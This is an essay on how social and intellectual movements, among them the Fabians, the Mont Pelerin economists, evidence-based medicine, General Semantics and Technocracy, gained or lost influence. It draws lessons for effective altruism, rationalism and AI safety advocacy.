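*Do Political Protests Matter* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used the weather to get round this problem. On 15 April 2009, between 440,000 and 810,000 Americans joined the first big rallies of the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending. Rain kept some people at home. The researchers compared places that had the same chance of rain on that date, some of which got rain and some of which stayed dry. If the rain affected later politics only by shrinking the rallies, any political differences that followed between the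 rainy and dry places must come from the rallies.

Places where it did not rain on the day of the rallies later had stronger local Tea Party groups and more Republican votes in the 2010 elections. An increase of 0.1 percentage points in the share of the population protesting raised the Republican share of the vote by 1.9 points. The Harvard Gazette's *Why the Tea Party protests mattered* reports that the rallies added between 3.2 and 5.8 million Republican votes nationally, or at least four per protester. Members of Congress also voted more conservatively after large rallies in their districts.

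These effects are large for one afternoon, and statisticians have questioned them. Gelman (2017) calls the analysis serious, but neighbouring places tend to have the same weather, so he thinks the study's 2,758 observations are worth more like five or ten independent ones. *Spurious Weather Effects* reports simulations in which the weather and the outcomes both followed regional patterns but were unrelated. Standard tests still found an effect up to 99% of the time.

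The Tea Party researchers partly answered this objection by repeating the calculation with rain on other dates between 1980 and 2008, when there were no such rallies. Weather is regional on those dates too, but none of them produced as large a combined effect.

It is harder to show that rain affected politics only through the rallies. Mellon (2025), in *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, reviewed 289 studies and found 194 variables that researchers had linked to the weather, any of which might be another way that rain affected politics. Plausible effects of this kind are often large enough to overturn published results. The rallies probably helped the Tea Party, but the estimate of votes per protester is much less certain.

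In *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, Gethin and Pons (2024) used a database of nearly all US protests to identify 14 movements between 2017 and 2022, on subjects including guns, immigration and the environment. They compared national opinion before and after each movement began, and also compared places with more and less protest. The protests set off a great deal of online activity, but Gethin and Pons found almost no effect on opinions or votes. The exception was the wave of protests after police killed George Floyd in 2020, which changed views on racial discrimination and won votes for the Democrats.

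The two studies' findings may differ because Tea Party supporters kept organising after the rallies, setting up local groups, raising money and backing candidates, whereas many recent movements have lacked stable leadership. That fits Gelman's view that protests work mainly by mobilising activists who then go into politics. Selection may also play a part, since researchers had more reason to study the Tea Party's first rallies once the movement had succeeded. The study of 14 movements is the better guide to a typical American protest.

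### Does pressure matter if the public already agrees?

A movement can also get credit for a law that politicians would have passed anyway because voters wanted it. In 2002, the sociologists Paul Burstein and April Linton reviewed a decade of research and found that parties, interest groups and movements affected policy no more than half the time. Few of the studies had taken public opinion into account. In a 2003 review, Burstein found that public opinion had a substantial effect on policy even after allowing for what these organisations did, and a stronger effect on the issues people cared about most.

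Controlling for public opinion can make a movement look less influential than it was. If campaigners spend ten years changing people's minds and the law then changes to match, the analysis will attribute the new law entirely to public opinion. This is a smaller problem for AI safety now, because large majorities already tell pollsters they want more regulation. Burstein's findings suggest that campaigners would gain more by making those people care about the issue than by persuading the remaining minority.

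### Choosing fair comparisons

The EA Forum thread *What are the top 10 social movements nearest in think-space to EA* asks for the movements first and then whether they succeeded. This is the right order, because anyone who looks at the outcomes first will be tempted to pick movements that support what they already believe.

Movements are most comparable when they have similar goals, recruits and opponents. The three communities differ on all of these, so a movement that is a good comparison for one community can be a bad comparison for another.

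| | Effective altruism | Rationalism | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Change how people give and choose careers | Change how people reason | Limit what companies and governments do with a profitable technology |
| Recruits | Mostly students and graduates | Mostly readers of long online essays | Researchers and policy staff, with some volunteers |
| Opponents | Critics of its ethics and, since 2026, the Trump administration | Few organised ones | Much of the AI industry, and officials who fear falling behind China |

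Evidence-based medicine is a reasonable comparison for EA's work on charities, because both tried to get professionals to choose what works. It is a weaker comparison for AI safety, because AI companies could lose billions of dollars from safety measures, while doctors faced no losses on that scale from following clinical trials.

Even when an outcome closely matches what a movement wanted, it might have happened without the movement. One way to check is to look at a neighbouring or rival country where the movement was much weaker. If that country made the same change at about the same time, the main cause may have been cheaper technology, a war or a shift in public opinion.

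Whether a movement counts as a success also depends on how long it is given to win. Because Chenoweth and Stephan gave each campaign a year from its peak to succeed, India's struggle for independence counts in their data as only a partial success. American women won the vote nationwide in 1920, 72 years after the convention at Seneca Falls called for it, and hardly anyone would call that a failure. EA could take as long and still succeed, although people who might have been saved will die in the meantime. AI safety campaigners who expect dangerous systems within ten years don't have that long, so for them a movement that took 72 years to win counts as a failure.

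## How have small groups changed policy and practice without a mass following?

A few thousand people, or even a few dozen, can sometimes change a country's laws or a profession's habits. The Fabian socialists in Britain, the free-market economists of the Mont Pelerin Society and the doctors who promoted evidence-based medicine all arguably did. Because these are famous successes, they are no guide to how often small groups succeed. But their histories are detailed enough to show how a small group can succeed and how much credit it deserves.

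### Socialism without many socialists

A circle of middle-class Londoners founded the Fabian Society in 1884. They wanted the community to own land and industry, and thought Britain could do this through Parliament and town councils, without a revolution. Their leading figures were Sidney Webb, a civil servant, and George Bernard Shaw, not yet famous as a playwright. The first thousand copies of their *Fabian Essays* sold out instantly, according to Courtemanche's *On the Publication of Fabian Essays in Socialism, December 1889*.

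The Fabian Society stayed small. *The History of the Fabian Society* (Pease, 1916) gives its membership as 861 in 1899 and 730 in 1904. At its peak in 1913, it had 2,804 members and about 500 more in local societies, or roughly one person in 14,000 of the population. Giving What We Can has about three times as many pledgers today.

The Fabians were small mostly by choice. In 1896 they declared that they did not ask the English people to join them and would support any party's measures that led towards socialism. Edward Pease, their secretary for 25 years, thought their work had been "not to make Socialists, but to make Socialism". The novelist H. G. Wells later urged them to recruit ten thousand members. They tried to expand, but Pease judged the attempt largely "an expensive failure".

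Webb and Shaw both called their method *permeation* but meant different things by it, as the historian Mark Bevir explains in *Varieties of Permeation*. Webb believed that nothing happened in England without the consent of a practical, intellectual class of fewer than 2,000 people in London. He wanted to supply them with facts and draft bills, mainly through the Liberal Party. Shaw wanted socialists to join Liberal organisations and draw the most radical members out into a new workers' party.

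In 1893 both men lost patience with the Liberals and wrote a tract attacking the government and urging the trade unions to raise £30,000 for fifty parliamentary candidates of their own. The unions didn't raise the money, and the tract offended ministers who had been friendly to the Fabians. The Fabians lost much of the goodwill that permeation depended on, and gained little.

The Fabians were luckier in 1900, when unions and socialist societies set up the committee that became the Labour Party. Pease, the only Fabian delegate, got a seat on its executive. He represented about 700 people, while the union leaders beside him represented around 100,000 each. The union leaders defended this arrangement, partly because members of socialist societies cared more about politics than most union members did. But most other Fabians showed little interest in the new party for several years.

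### How a window opens

The Fabians had more direct influence on schools. In 1901 more than half of England's children went to voluntary schools, many of them run by churches. These schools were short of staff and equipment, and a court had just narrowed what the elected school boards could provide. That January the Fabians published a plan to put schools under town and county councils, and quickly circulated 20,000 copies. The Conservative government passed a similar scheme in 1902. When it extended the scheme to London the next year, the Fabians proposed thirteen amendments and the House of Commons adopted eleven. Only a few dozen members had taken part in the debates that settled the Society's policy.

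The political scientist John Kingdon developed a theory of such moments in 1984, after studying American health and transport policy. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces his theory to a 1972 paper by Cohen, March and Olsen, who had argued that problems, solutions and decision-makers often exist independently and come together in unpredictable ways. Kingdon described three processes that run more or less separately:

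- Officials come to see some condition as a problem, perhaps because of a disaster or new figures.
- Specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone in power wants them.
- Political conditions change, for instance through an election or a shift in the public mood.

A *policy window* opens when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a political opportunity coincide, and it may soon close. i2Insights' *A primer on policy entrepreneurs* describes the people who try to use these windows. They invest time, energy, reputation and sometimes money in a proposal, hoping for a return later.

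The Education Act fits this account well. The failing schools and the court ruling were the problem, and the Fabians had a detailed proposal ready. The political opportunity was a Conservative government with no attachment to the school boards, which its Liberal opponents had created. To use this opportunity, the Fabians had to support a bill that Liberals and Labour both denounced.

But analysts can make almost any law fit Kingdon's theory after it has passed. They can say that a window was open whenever a bill succeeds and shut whenever one fails. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, argues that the theory's flexible metaphor is a weakness and that most scholars apply it superficially. Kingdon's idea is more useful as advice to campaigners to finish their proposals before a crisis, because they will have little time afterwards.

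### How much did the Fabians change?

The claim that the Education Act followed the Fabian plan comes from the Society's own secretary, and the Conservatives had other reasons to pass it, such as getting public money to Church schools. The eleven amendments are better evidence of influence, because they concerned details the government had no strong reason to choose on its own.

Admirers have made much larger claims. *Power Politics and the Labour Party* (1952), an essay from *New Fabian Essays* reprinted by Dissent, called the welfare state the Fabians' "monument". At first, most historians also accepted the Fabians' view that they had done more than anyone to establish socialism in Britain. Eric Hobsbawm and Alan McBriar later led a reaction against this view, arguing that Labour grew out of the unions and the Independent Labour Party, a separate socialist group, and that the Fabians had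 ignored or opposed both. Bevir thinks both sides are partly right but wrongly assume the Fabians had a single strategy. Many Fabians, including Shaw, had wanted an independent party all along.

Bismarck's conservative government introduced sickness insurance in Germany in 1883, before the Fabian Society existed. When a Liberal government proposed national insurance in Britain in 1911, the Fabians campaigned against it and lost. Five years later Pease, who had disagreed with his colleagues, wrote that people would regard anyone who wanted to repeal the scheme as a lunatic.

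Labour won its first large majority in 1945, and 229 of its MPs were Fabians, according to the Fabian Society's *The future of the left since 1884*. That was more than half of the party's MPs. It shows how respectable the Society had become, though some ambitious candidates may have joined for that reason.

Britain would probably have built some kind of welfare state without the Fabians. They more clearly influenced how public services worked than whether the country had them. Pease admitted that they had mostly explained and justified changes already under way, and that they had made little progress on their main aim. By 1916 politicians had adopted the parts of Fabian socialism that could coexist with capitalism, such as old-age pensions and national insurance, but private ownership of land and capital was almost as strong as it had been thirty years earlier.

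### The economists who waited

One Fabian project ended up helping the Fabians' opponents. In 1895 Webb used a supporter's bequest to found the London School of Economics, and he wanted it to teach the best economics, whether or not that supported socialism. In 1931 the school hired Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian who came to believe that central planning led to tyranny.

In 1938 Hayek and 25 other intellectuals met in Paris to discuss reviving liberalism, in the European sense of free markets and limited government. They wanted a path between socialism and the hands-off economics of the nineteenth century, and one of them called it neoliberalism. The war interrupted their plans. In 1944 Hayek published *The Road to Serfdom*, and an abridged version in *Reader's Digest* brought it to a mass audience.

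Hayek used his new fame to try again. In December 1946 he invited 58 people to a ten-day meeting the following April at Mont Pèlerin, a Swiss mountain village. An American charitable fund paid for the Americans to attend, and a Swiss businessman found the money for the Europeans (Butler 2022, *Scaling the Heights*).

The Mont Pelerin Society, which they founded there, takes no votes, publishes no manifestos and supports no party. Hayek thought that politicians follow public opinion, which teachers, journalists and other writers shape using ideas they get from scholars. He therefore thought that to change policy he would have to start with the scholars and wait. Antony Fisher, a former fighter pilot who had read the *Digest* version of Hayek's book, asked him whether he should go into politics. Hayek told him to reach the intellectuals first.

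Fisher took the advice and started the Institute of Economic Affairs in London in 1955. He funded his political interests with money he made by bringing factory farming of chickens to Britain. Vaughan reports in *What the EA community can learn from the rise of the neoliberals* that by 1987 the institute had 250 major corporate supporters and a budget worth about £1.6 million in 2016 money. Fisher's foundation also helped create 36 similar institutes in 18 countries. Hayek moved to Chicago in 1950, where an outside foundation paid his salary.

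For two decades all this had little visible effect on British or American policy. Then, in the 1970s, inflation and unemployment rose together in several rich countries. Most governments relied on the economics of John Maynard Keynes, and their advisers had expected one to fall when the other rose. Milton Friedman, a Chicago economist and member of the Society, blamed inflation on governments that let the money supply grow too fast. He thought the main job of thinkers was to keep alternatives available until events forced a change.

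Chile's military dictatorship was among the first governments to try these alternatives. It turned to economists trained at the University of Chicago and didn't need voters to agree. In 1979 Paul Volcker became head of the US central bank and restricted the money supply, and Margaret Thatcher became Britain's prime minister. Ronald Reagan won the American presidency the following year.

### Would the crisis have been enough?

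Some of this would have happened without Hayek's friends. A Democratic president, Jimmy Carter, appointed Volcker and freed American airlines to set their own fares. In 1976, three years before Thatcher took office, Britain's Labour government adopted targets for the money supply and cut spending while negotiating a loan from the International Monetary Fund. High inflation forces any government to act, and restricting the money supply was an obvious response. The economists probably mattered more where the crisis left governments a choice. For example, inflation gave Thatcher no pressing reason to sell the state telephone company.

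The financial crisis of 2008 led to much less change, although many people blamed it on free-market policies. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, a study for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2017) suggests that no rival system was ready this time. That supports the idea that a crisis leads to major change only when an alternative is ready. But critics of the banks had proposals in 2008, and the banks had a lot of influence over which ones became law.

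Money may explain neoliberalism's success better than crises or ideas do. Muehlhauser thinks the biggest reason may be that neoliberalism promised large benefits to big companies and rich people, who promoted it aggressively from the 1970s onwards. If so, the same strategy could fail for a movement whose ideas don't make anyone powerful richer. Businessmen had supported the economists from the start, so we can't know how the economists would have done without that money.

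Business support can also do harm. American conservatives set up law firms to counter liberal victories in the courts, but the local businessmen who supported them dropped their free-market principles whenever government intervention helped their own companies. In a 1980 report, Michael Horowitz advised the movement to depend less on business and compete for influence in universities, and several conservative foundations changed their spending accordingly. They also funded university programmes in the economic analysis of law. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended training seminars run by Henry Manne, the field's main organiser. AI safety campaigners who accept money from Anthropic could face the same problem as those law firms if the company's interests and theirs diverge.

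Neoliberalism also changed as it spread. The Nation's *Mountain Views* reviews a history by Angus Burgin that disputes the view of the early Society as an anti-government crusade. By the 1980s, the governments the Society had influenced were known mainly for cutting regulation and selling state companies. Vaughan suggests that unquestioning faith in markets led to some of the financial deregulation that may have contributed to the 2008 crash.

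Even people sympathetic to the Society disagree about how much it achieved. Its historian Max Hartwell, whom Butler quotes, wrote that it has "no demonstrably proven role in world affairs", though many of its members became ministers or won Nobel prizes. Econlib's *Quinn Slobodian and some unlikely admirers of the Mont Pelerin Society* points out that free-market journalists are still a minority, a poor result for a plan to win over intellectuals. Governments adopted many of the policies anyway, so Hayek may have been wrong that intellectuals had to be won over first.

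### How medicine came to rely on trials

In 1972 a trial found that a short, cheap course of steroids for women about to give birth too early could save their babies' lives. Seven more trials had reported by 1991, and together they suggested that the treatment cut the odds of these babies dying by 30 to 50%. But nobody published a systematic review of the trials until 1989, so most obstetricians didn't realise how well the treatment worked, and babies died whom it could have saved.

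Evidence-based medicine set out to prevent failures like this. The British epidemiologist Archie Cochrane had argued in an influential 1972 book that health services should rely on treatments that had passed randomised trials. From 1978 David Sackett and his colleagues at McMaster University in Canada taught doctors to judge research for themselves, and in the 1980s they turned their lessons into journal articles and a textbook. Their colleague Gordon Guyatt coined the term "evidence-based medicine" in 1990, according to *The history of evidence-based medicine*.

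The movement's founding paper appeared in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* on 4 November 1992. A doctor writing about it on the medical blog KevinMD (2013) couldn't recall noticing it at the time. But one of the journal's editors championed a long series of guides to using research, and the guides proved very popular. In 1993 researchers from several countries founded the Cochrane Collaboration to produce systematic reviews, which gather all the trials of a treatment, judge their quality and, where possible, combine their results.

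Organisations with power over doctors took up these methods too. In 1984 an American association of health insurers had begun to develop a formal way of using evidence to decide which new technologies to cover. In the 1990s a US government agency funded guidelines and then centres for reviewing evidence. Medical schools began teaching the approach as a normal part of the job, so new doctors could learn it without knowing there had been a movement.

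Policy windows explain little of this, because the doctors didn't need one big government decision. They could persuade one journal, medical school or insurer at a time. In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, the sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005) offer a theory that fits better. They argue that people who want to change how a field thinks have to organise, much as protesters do, because they compete with established colleagues for jobs, money and attention. The theory has four propositions.

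1. These movements are more likely to emerge when *high-status* people in the field are unhappy with its main ideas. Sackett and Guyatt were professors, so other doctors couldn't easily dismiss them as outsiders.
2. They are more likely to succeed with access to *resources* such as jobs, funding and prestige. McMaster provided the jobs, and a leading journal provided space and prestige.
3. They need *recruiting sites*, where members have sustained contact with potential converts. The McMaster courses did this for doctors, and university groups do it for effective altruism.
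4. They have to *frame* their ideas in ways that appeal to people's existing concerns. Few doctors would want to say that they practised medicine without evidence.

The Fabians fit the first proposition poorly, since Shaw was unknown when he edited their bestselling essays. The second and third can be misleading too, because money and recruits also go to movements that are already winning. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, an interview for MIRI, Muehlhauser (2014) describes the propositions as a starting point drawn from case studies rather than the result of a comprehensive analysis. Frickel said in the interview that we can learn little from single case studies about the wider conditions in which such movements succeed, and called for comparisons.

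### What the doctors gained and lost

Medicine was already moving towards using trials. Since 1962, American law had required drug companies to show that new drugs worked. Computers were making research easier to search, and insurers wanted a respectable reason not to pay for useless treatments. These pressures would probably have produced some version of evidence-based medicine anyway. The movement itself contributed a set of methods and thousands of reviews. Doctors were also more willing to accept rules from other doctors than from insurers.

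From early on, critics accused Sackett and his colleagues of promoting "cookbook" medicine, in which doctors follow recipes instead of using their judgement. In 1996 Sackett and his co-authors replied with a definition that referred to decisions about individual patients. Djulbegovic and Guyatt (2017), in *Progress in evidence-based medicine*, acknowledge that evidence alone is not enough and say that the movement has increasingly emphasised patients' values. But a guideline written for the average patient easily becomes a target for every patient. Drug companies also pay for many trials, so the treatments with the most evidence are often those that companies can sell.

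### What each group achieved

The table gives rough judgements on the five measures of becoming mainstream. The Fabian column covers the years up to 1945.

| | Fabians | Mont Pelerin economists | Evidence-based medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | High among people active in politics | Low for the Society, high for Hayek and Friedman | High among doctors, low among patients |
| Agreement | High for public services, much lower for common ownership of all industry | Mixed: more support for fighting inflation than for shrinking public services | Very high |
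| Salience | High by 1945, after depression and war | High in the 1970s because of inflation | Low among voters |
| Active membership | About 3,300 in 1913 | Hundreds | Thousands of researchers, hardly any patients |
| Institutional adoption | Partial | High in several countries | Very high |

None of the three had a large membership, and none made the public care about its issue on its own. Depression, war and inflation made voters care about economic policy, and the doctors never needed voters to care about their issue. The party the Fabians had helped to found later came to need them less. Sullivan, in *Fabianism*, blames their loss of influence mainly on their elitism, but also on Keynes's economics and the growing strength of the labour movement.

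Evidence-based medicine is the closest match for effective altruism's method. GiveWell examines trials of malaria nets much as Cochrane reviewers examine trials of drugs, and both publish their reasoning. But a doctor who ignores good evidence may have to justify it to colleagues, insurers or a court, while a donor doesn't have to justify it to anyone. Doctors also share the goal of helping their patient recover, whereas effective altruists ask donors to choose whom to help, such as a local hospice or strangers abroad. Effective altruism's methods should therefore spread more easily among staff of aid agencies and foundations, whose employers can require them to use evidence, than among ordinary donors.

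AI safety's policy work looks most like the Fabians'. Its researchers draft rules, advise officials and work with any party that will listen. They also disagree, as Webb and Shaw did, about whether to advise those in power or organise against them. Like the Fabians in 1893, they could lose access to officials by attacking them before they have enough voters or money to do without that access.

AI safety's early influence also has something in common with the rise of bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine, which Muehlhauser examined in more depth than his other cases. In the 1960s, heart transplants and research scandals raised questions that America's main medical association had left to individual doctors. A small group of theologians and philosophers worked on these questions full-time, with perhaps $10 million to $20 million from philanthropists and other early funders by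 the end of the 1970s. When government commissions and courts needed experts, these were the people available. European countries had the same technologies, but doctors' organisations there had kept control of medical ethics, and bioethicists had much less influence.

Physicists had an early say on controlling nuclear weapons, and AI safety researchers similarly got their ideas into company policies and European law when few other people were working on catastrophic risks. The advantage of being early is shrinking now that AI companies employ lobbyists and finance super PACs. The Mont Pelerin economists are also a risky model, because they could wait for a crisis with big business on their side, while much of the AI industry opposes binding rules.

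In Kingdon's terms, the runaway agents of summer 2026 gave Congress a problem, and there are already many proposals. The political opportunity is missing because the Trump administration doesn't want to slow down and few Americans base their vote on the issue. A worse accident could change that within days. Legislators in a hurry would then look for a bill that was ready to pass, and they might choose Anthropic's.

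## Why did some intellectual movements stay small or collapse?

Many clever, well-connected groups had far less influence than the Fabians or the Mont Pelerin economists. In 2025 someone in effective altruism looked for movements that had risen among educated people, suffered a largely self-inflicted crisis like the collapse of FTX, and then declined. The five they found were New Atheism, the Saint-Simonians, Technocracy, the early Quakers and Moral Re-Armament, a campaign for personal morality whose founder had thanked heaven for Hitler in a 1936 interview. Only the Quakers recovered, and the author concluded that EA probably wouldn't regain its former influence.

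One in five isn't a recovery rate, though, because the list includes only movements that declined after a crisis and omits any that had a scandal without declining. The author also assumed that EA was in decline, but CEA's programmes turned out to be growing again that year. The five cases are more useful for showing how movements fail, though they don't include General Semantics, the closest precedent for rationalism.

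### An earlier school of clear thinking

Alfred Korzybski, a Polish engineer who settled in the United States, believed that much human misery came from confusing words with the things they describe. Yudkowsky later took the title for the first part of his collected LessWrong essays from Korzybski's saying that the map is not the territory. In *Science and Sanity* (1933), Korzybski proposed a remedy called General Semantics, which taught students small habits of speech and thought. They might attach a date to a name, because Smith in 1968 and Smith in 2008 may have little in common, or number the members of a group as a reminder that lawyer 1 is not lawyer 2. Some later followers tried to avoid the verb "to be" because they thought "John is a liberal" makes a label sound like a full description of John.

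The Institute of General Semantics opened in Chicago in 1938 with $25,000 from the heir to a plumbing fortune (Levinson 2013, *A Brief History of the Institute of General Semantics*). Korzybski taught about six seminars a year there. The novelist Robert Heinlein and the psychologist Abraham Maslow were among those who attended the Institute's events. Popular books reached many more people, especially S. I. Hayakawa's *Language in Action*, a Book-of-the-Month Club selection in 1941. The publicity made the Institute profitable for a while (Kodish 2015, *Korzybski*). SF Encyclopedia's *General Semantics* puts the movement's peak in the 1940s and 1950s.

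By then the movement had two organisations competing for the same supporters. In 1942 some of Korzybski's students had founded a society to interest the public and publish a journal. Members paid $10 a year, half of which went to the Institute. After the war the society kept the whole sum, so the Institute had to sign up members of its own. In 1949 the society's president ran for re-election on a plan to merge the two. Hayakawa, who edited the journal, ran against him and won. Korzybski died the following March. The two organisations did not merge until 2004, and by 2013 a small group of volunteers was running the Institute.

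In *Why did General Semantics fail?* (2019), the forecaster Nuño Sempere suggests eight possible causes of the movement's decline, including infighting, the founder's death and a shortage of money. Those three would explain a bad decade better than the half-century that followed. A more serious possibility on his list is that the training didn't do enough for people. If graduates had reliably made better decisions, employers would have had a reason to keep paying for it. Someone who ran the Institute after Korzybski guessed that she had known about 30 people who adequately mastered the system. She regretted popularising it before training a competent core, but such a core would have helped only if mastery was worth the effort. Sempere isn't sure it was, since anyone who spent three months on General Semantics could have used that time to learn programming.

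Other people also taught much of what was useful in general semantics. Cognitive behavioural therapists train patients to question their interpretation of an event, and Albert Ellis, who pioneered one form of this therapy, acknowledged Korzybski's influence. Garner (2026), in *Garner the Grammarian*, finds that the movement's principles survive in fields such as linguistics. Some of these shared ideas came from the movement, though others probably arose independently.

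Rationalism has the same weak point as General Semantics, because no large randomised trial has shown that its workshops make people much better at running their lives. But its main texts are free online, so it depends less on a founder's seminars, and LessWrong has already survived one slump. Worry about AI also gave members an urgent problem to reason about and donors a reason to donate, while General Semantics never had a similar problem of its own.

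### Technocracy's winter of fame

Stuart Chase, an accountant, wrote the first popular book on General Semantics. In 1920 he had belonged to the Technical Alliance, a New York group led by Howard Scott, who thought engineers should run industry. Scott wanted to measure all goods by the energy it took to make them. He and his associates eventually worked out a plan to replace money with energy certificates. Every citizen would get an equal share, and the certificates would expire so that nobody could hoard them.

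Scott's credentials were doubtful from the start. *The Technocrats 1919-1967* (Adair, 1970) quotes an engineer who met Scott around 1920 and could not believe he was a trained technician. The Alliance's prospectus listed people as members without consulting them. The group fell apart in 1921 after Scott declined to hand over its accounts.

Howard Scott got another chance during the Great Depression. In 1932 he was directing a survey of energy and employment at Columbia University. He had finished about 150 of a planned 3,000 charts when newspapers reported that they had pointed to a crash in 1930, a year after the actual crash. By December, Technocracy was the subject of sermons and radio jokes, and one Californian publisher sold 10,000 copies of a pamphlet in two days. Clubs formed around the country, with perhaps a quarter of a million members at their peak in early 1933, according to American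 Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia*.

On 13 January 1933 Scott explained his ideas on national radio. He rambled about doom while denying that he was predicting any, and within days Columbia was distancing itself from him. But the trouble seems to have started before the speech. The sociologist Henry Elsner counted articles for and against Technocracy in the *New York Times* and the *Detroit News*, and Adair reproduces his figures. In the two weeks up to 7 January, 7 articles were favourable and 19 hostile, compared with 10 and 23 in the two weeks from 15 January, so the balance hardly moved. Journalists had already turned against Technocracy once they looked at it closely, and the speech did little to change their minds.

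The New Deal can't explain this fall either, because Roosevelt didn't take office until March, though it may have made a revival harder. Even so, Adair finds that membership probably peaked between 1938 and 1940, long after the newspapers had moved on. That conflicts with the figure of a quarter of a million for 1933 unless most of the early clubs were loose gatherings of curious people, which seems likely.

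Akin (1977), in *Technocracy and the American dream*, blames the decline on the Technocrats' failure to reconcile rule by engineers with democracy. Adair's comparison with the Social Credit movement in Alberta supports this view. Social Credit had broadly similar economic theories, which Adair thinks were no more rational, but its supporters stood for election and won the province in 1935. The Technocrats refused to take part in party politics, so sympathetic voters had no way to help them.

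They were also waiting for a collapse of the price system that never came. Scott's organisation predicted it for 1937, and later for some time before 1940. A close deadline may have attracted recruits, judging by when membership peaked. After the war the predictions became vaguer, dissent grew, and from 1948 membership fell steadily. Adair adds that people who think a revolution is both near and inevitable have little reason to work for it.

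AI safety is less exposed to that last problem, because most of its supporters think disaster is avoidable and want to help avoid it. Rapid progress in AI has also made the field's early worries look more reasonable. Predicting a date for disaster is still risky. If people give up careers because they expect a catastrophe by 2030 and none happens, they will want an explanation, and it will be hard to check whether precautions prevented it, even if they did.

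### New Atheism loses its opponent

New Atheism got its name in 2006, the year Richard Dawkins published *The God Delusion*. He and a few other bestselling authors argued that religion was false and harmful and deserved ridicule. They had a large audience among people alarmed by the attacks of 11 September 2001 and by the religious right's influence on President George W. Bush.

In 2011 Rebecca Watson, an American blogger, said in a video that a man had got into a hotel lift with her at four in the morning after a conference and invited her to his room. She asked men not to do that. Dawkins mocked her complaint by comparing it with what women suffer in some Muslim countries, and a furious argument followed. One side tried to build Atheism+, a version of atheism committed to social justice, but it soon faded. Some of their opponents joined the online campaign against "wokeness". Christopher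 Hitchens, perhaps the movement's best debater, died in December 2011.

The quarrel clearly divided New Atheists, but religion was also losing importance in American politics at about the same time. By Barack Obama's second term, the economy and immigration mattered more. Scott Alexander has argued that New Atheism gave its followers an explanation of what was wrong with the world, and that many of them later replaced it with one centred on racism and sexism. If he is right, the argument about the lift only showed which explanation each person already preferred. Because the quarrel and the shift in politics happened within a few years of each other, nobody can say how long the movement would have lasted without the quarrel.

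New Atheism collapsed while religion was losing members in the United States. The share of American adults with no religion rose from about one in six in 2007 to nearly three in ten by the early 2020s. That rise began in the 1990s, so Dawkins was not responsible for much of it.

### Did the Saint-Simonians leave nothing behind?

The comte de Saint-Simon, a French nobleman who died in 1825, thought scientists and industrialists should rebuild society after the Revolution and Napoleon. His followers wanted to reward people by their ability and work, and to improve the lives of the poorest class. Harvard Graduate School of Design's *Les Saint-Simoniens* reports that hundreds of engineers, doctors and lawyers joined over the next decade.

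Two of his disciples, Amand Bazard and Prosper Enfantin, shared the leadership until 1831, when Bazard left. Bazard wanted a political movement, while Enfantin was turning it into a religion. Enfantin took his closest followers to live at Ménilmontant, on the edge of Paris, where he attacked marriage, announced that God had chosen him, and predicted the arrival of a female messiah. In 1832 the government tried him and two colleagues for offending public morals, and the movement did not stay united after the trial. The comparison from 2025, which was meant to exclude cases of state repression, treats this as a scandal, but it was partly scandal and partly repression.

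The movement left more of a lasting imprint than the same comparison concludes. The historian Robert Carlisle, in Ohio University's *Saint-Simonians*, traces where its members were by the revolution of 1848. Enfantin was an administrator of the Paris to Lyon railway. Michel Chevalier, who had stood trial with him, held a chair in political economy at the Collège de France. Hippolyte Carnot was briefly minister of education, and women from the movement led the feminist press.

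The brothers Émile and Isaac Pereire went furthest. They opened France's first passenger railway in 1837, then built lines in Spain, Italy, Switzerland and Austria-Hungary. To pay for the railways, they founded the Crédit Mobilier, which Manchester University Press' *Emile and Isaac Pereire* calls Europe's first investment bank of any size. The idea had roots in the movement, whose members had looked forward to a worldwide economy under one enormous bank (Eckalbar, 1979, *The Saint‐Simonians in Industry and Economic Development*).

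Enfantin played a smaller part in the Suez Canal. He went to Egypt in 1833 and failed to win over its ruler. In 1846 he set up a society to study the route, and the next year its surveyors found that the Mediterranean and the Red Sea were at almost the same level. An engineer on Napoleon's expedition had put the difference at about nine metres. Ferdinand de Lesseps, who had discussed the idea with Enfantin in Egypt and later learned of the society's plans, built the canal without him.

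It is unclear how much credit Saint-Simonianism deserves for this. Britain already had railways, and France would have built them anyway. The movement had also recruited some of France's best-trained young engineers, many of whom would have done well without it. The bank is the best evidence of the movement's influence because its design followed an idea the members had shared. Their common purpose didn't last. In 1848 some former members sat in the new republic's assembly, while others feared the republic would seize their railways. Chevalier opposed the republic's program of work for the unemployed, and former comrades took away his professorship.

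### What the Quakers could repair

George Fox's followers, the Quakers, began preaching in England around 1650 that anyone could hear God without clergy. By the 1660s the Quakers numbered in the tens of thousands. In 1656 one of their leaders, James Nayler, rode into Bristol in imitation of Christ entering Jerusalem. Parliament punished him savagely for blasphemy, and many people blamed the Quakers as a whole.

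Quakers believed that God could speak through anyone, so it was unclear who had the authority to say that Nayler was mistaken. Fox spent the following years organising the movement, and in 1666 other leaders wrote a set of stricter rules for every meeting to hear. Local groups could now correct or disown a member, so one reckless person could no longer speak for everybody. The rules did not stop the government, which went on arresting Quakers until the political climate changed. Parliament passed the Toleration Act in 1689.

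The recovery also looks less complete over a longer period. Some Quakers broke away in the 1670s because they disliked the new discipline. Quakerism grew in the American colonies, but in Britain it shrank from perhaps 60,000 people in the late seventeenth century to about 14,000 in the middle of the nineteenth. One reason was that meetings expelled members who married outsiders, a rule they dropped only around 1860. The few who remained were committed enough to play a large part in the campaign against slavery.

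EA could copy only part of this. CEA can bar people from its conferences, but nobody can stop a billionaire from calling himself an effective altruist. Clearer rules about whose money to accept, and who may criticise a donor, would more directly address what went wrong with FTX, which left some lasting dislike of EA among people who heard about it. Reorganisation can make another such failure less likely, but it can't give students a reason to join.

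### Why strict groups are committed and often small

The American economist Laurence Iannaccone developed an explanation for why people stay in groups that expel members for their choice of spouse. He was studying churches. In the 1960s, relaxed Protestant denominations in the United States were shrinking and stricter ones were growing. Dean Kelley, a researcher at the National Council of Churches, thought strict churches were better at giving members' lives meaning. Ferguson (2014), in *The Optimal Level of Strictness and Congregational Growth*, explains how Iannaccone added an economic mechanism.

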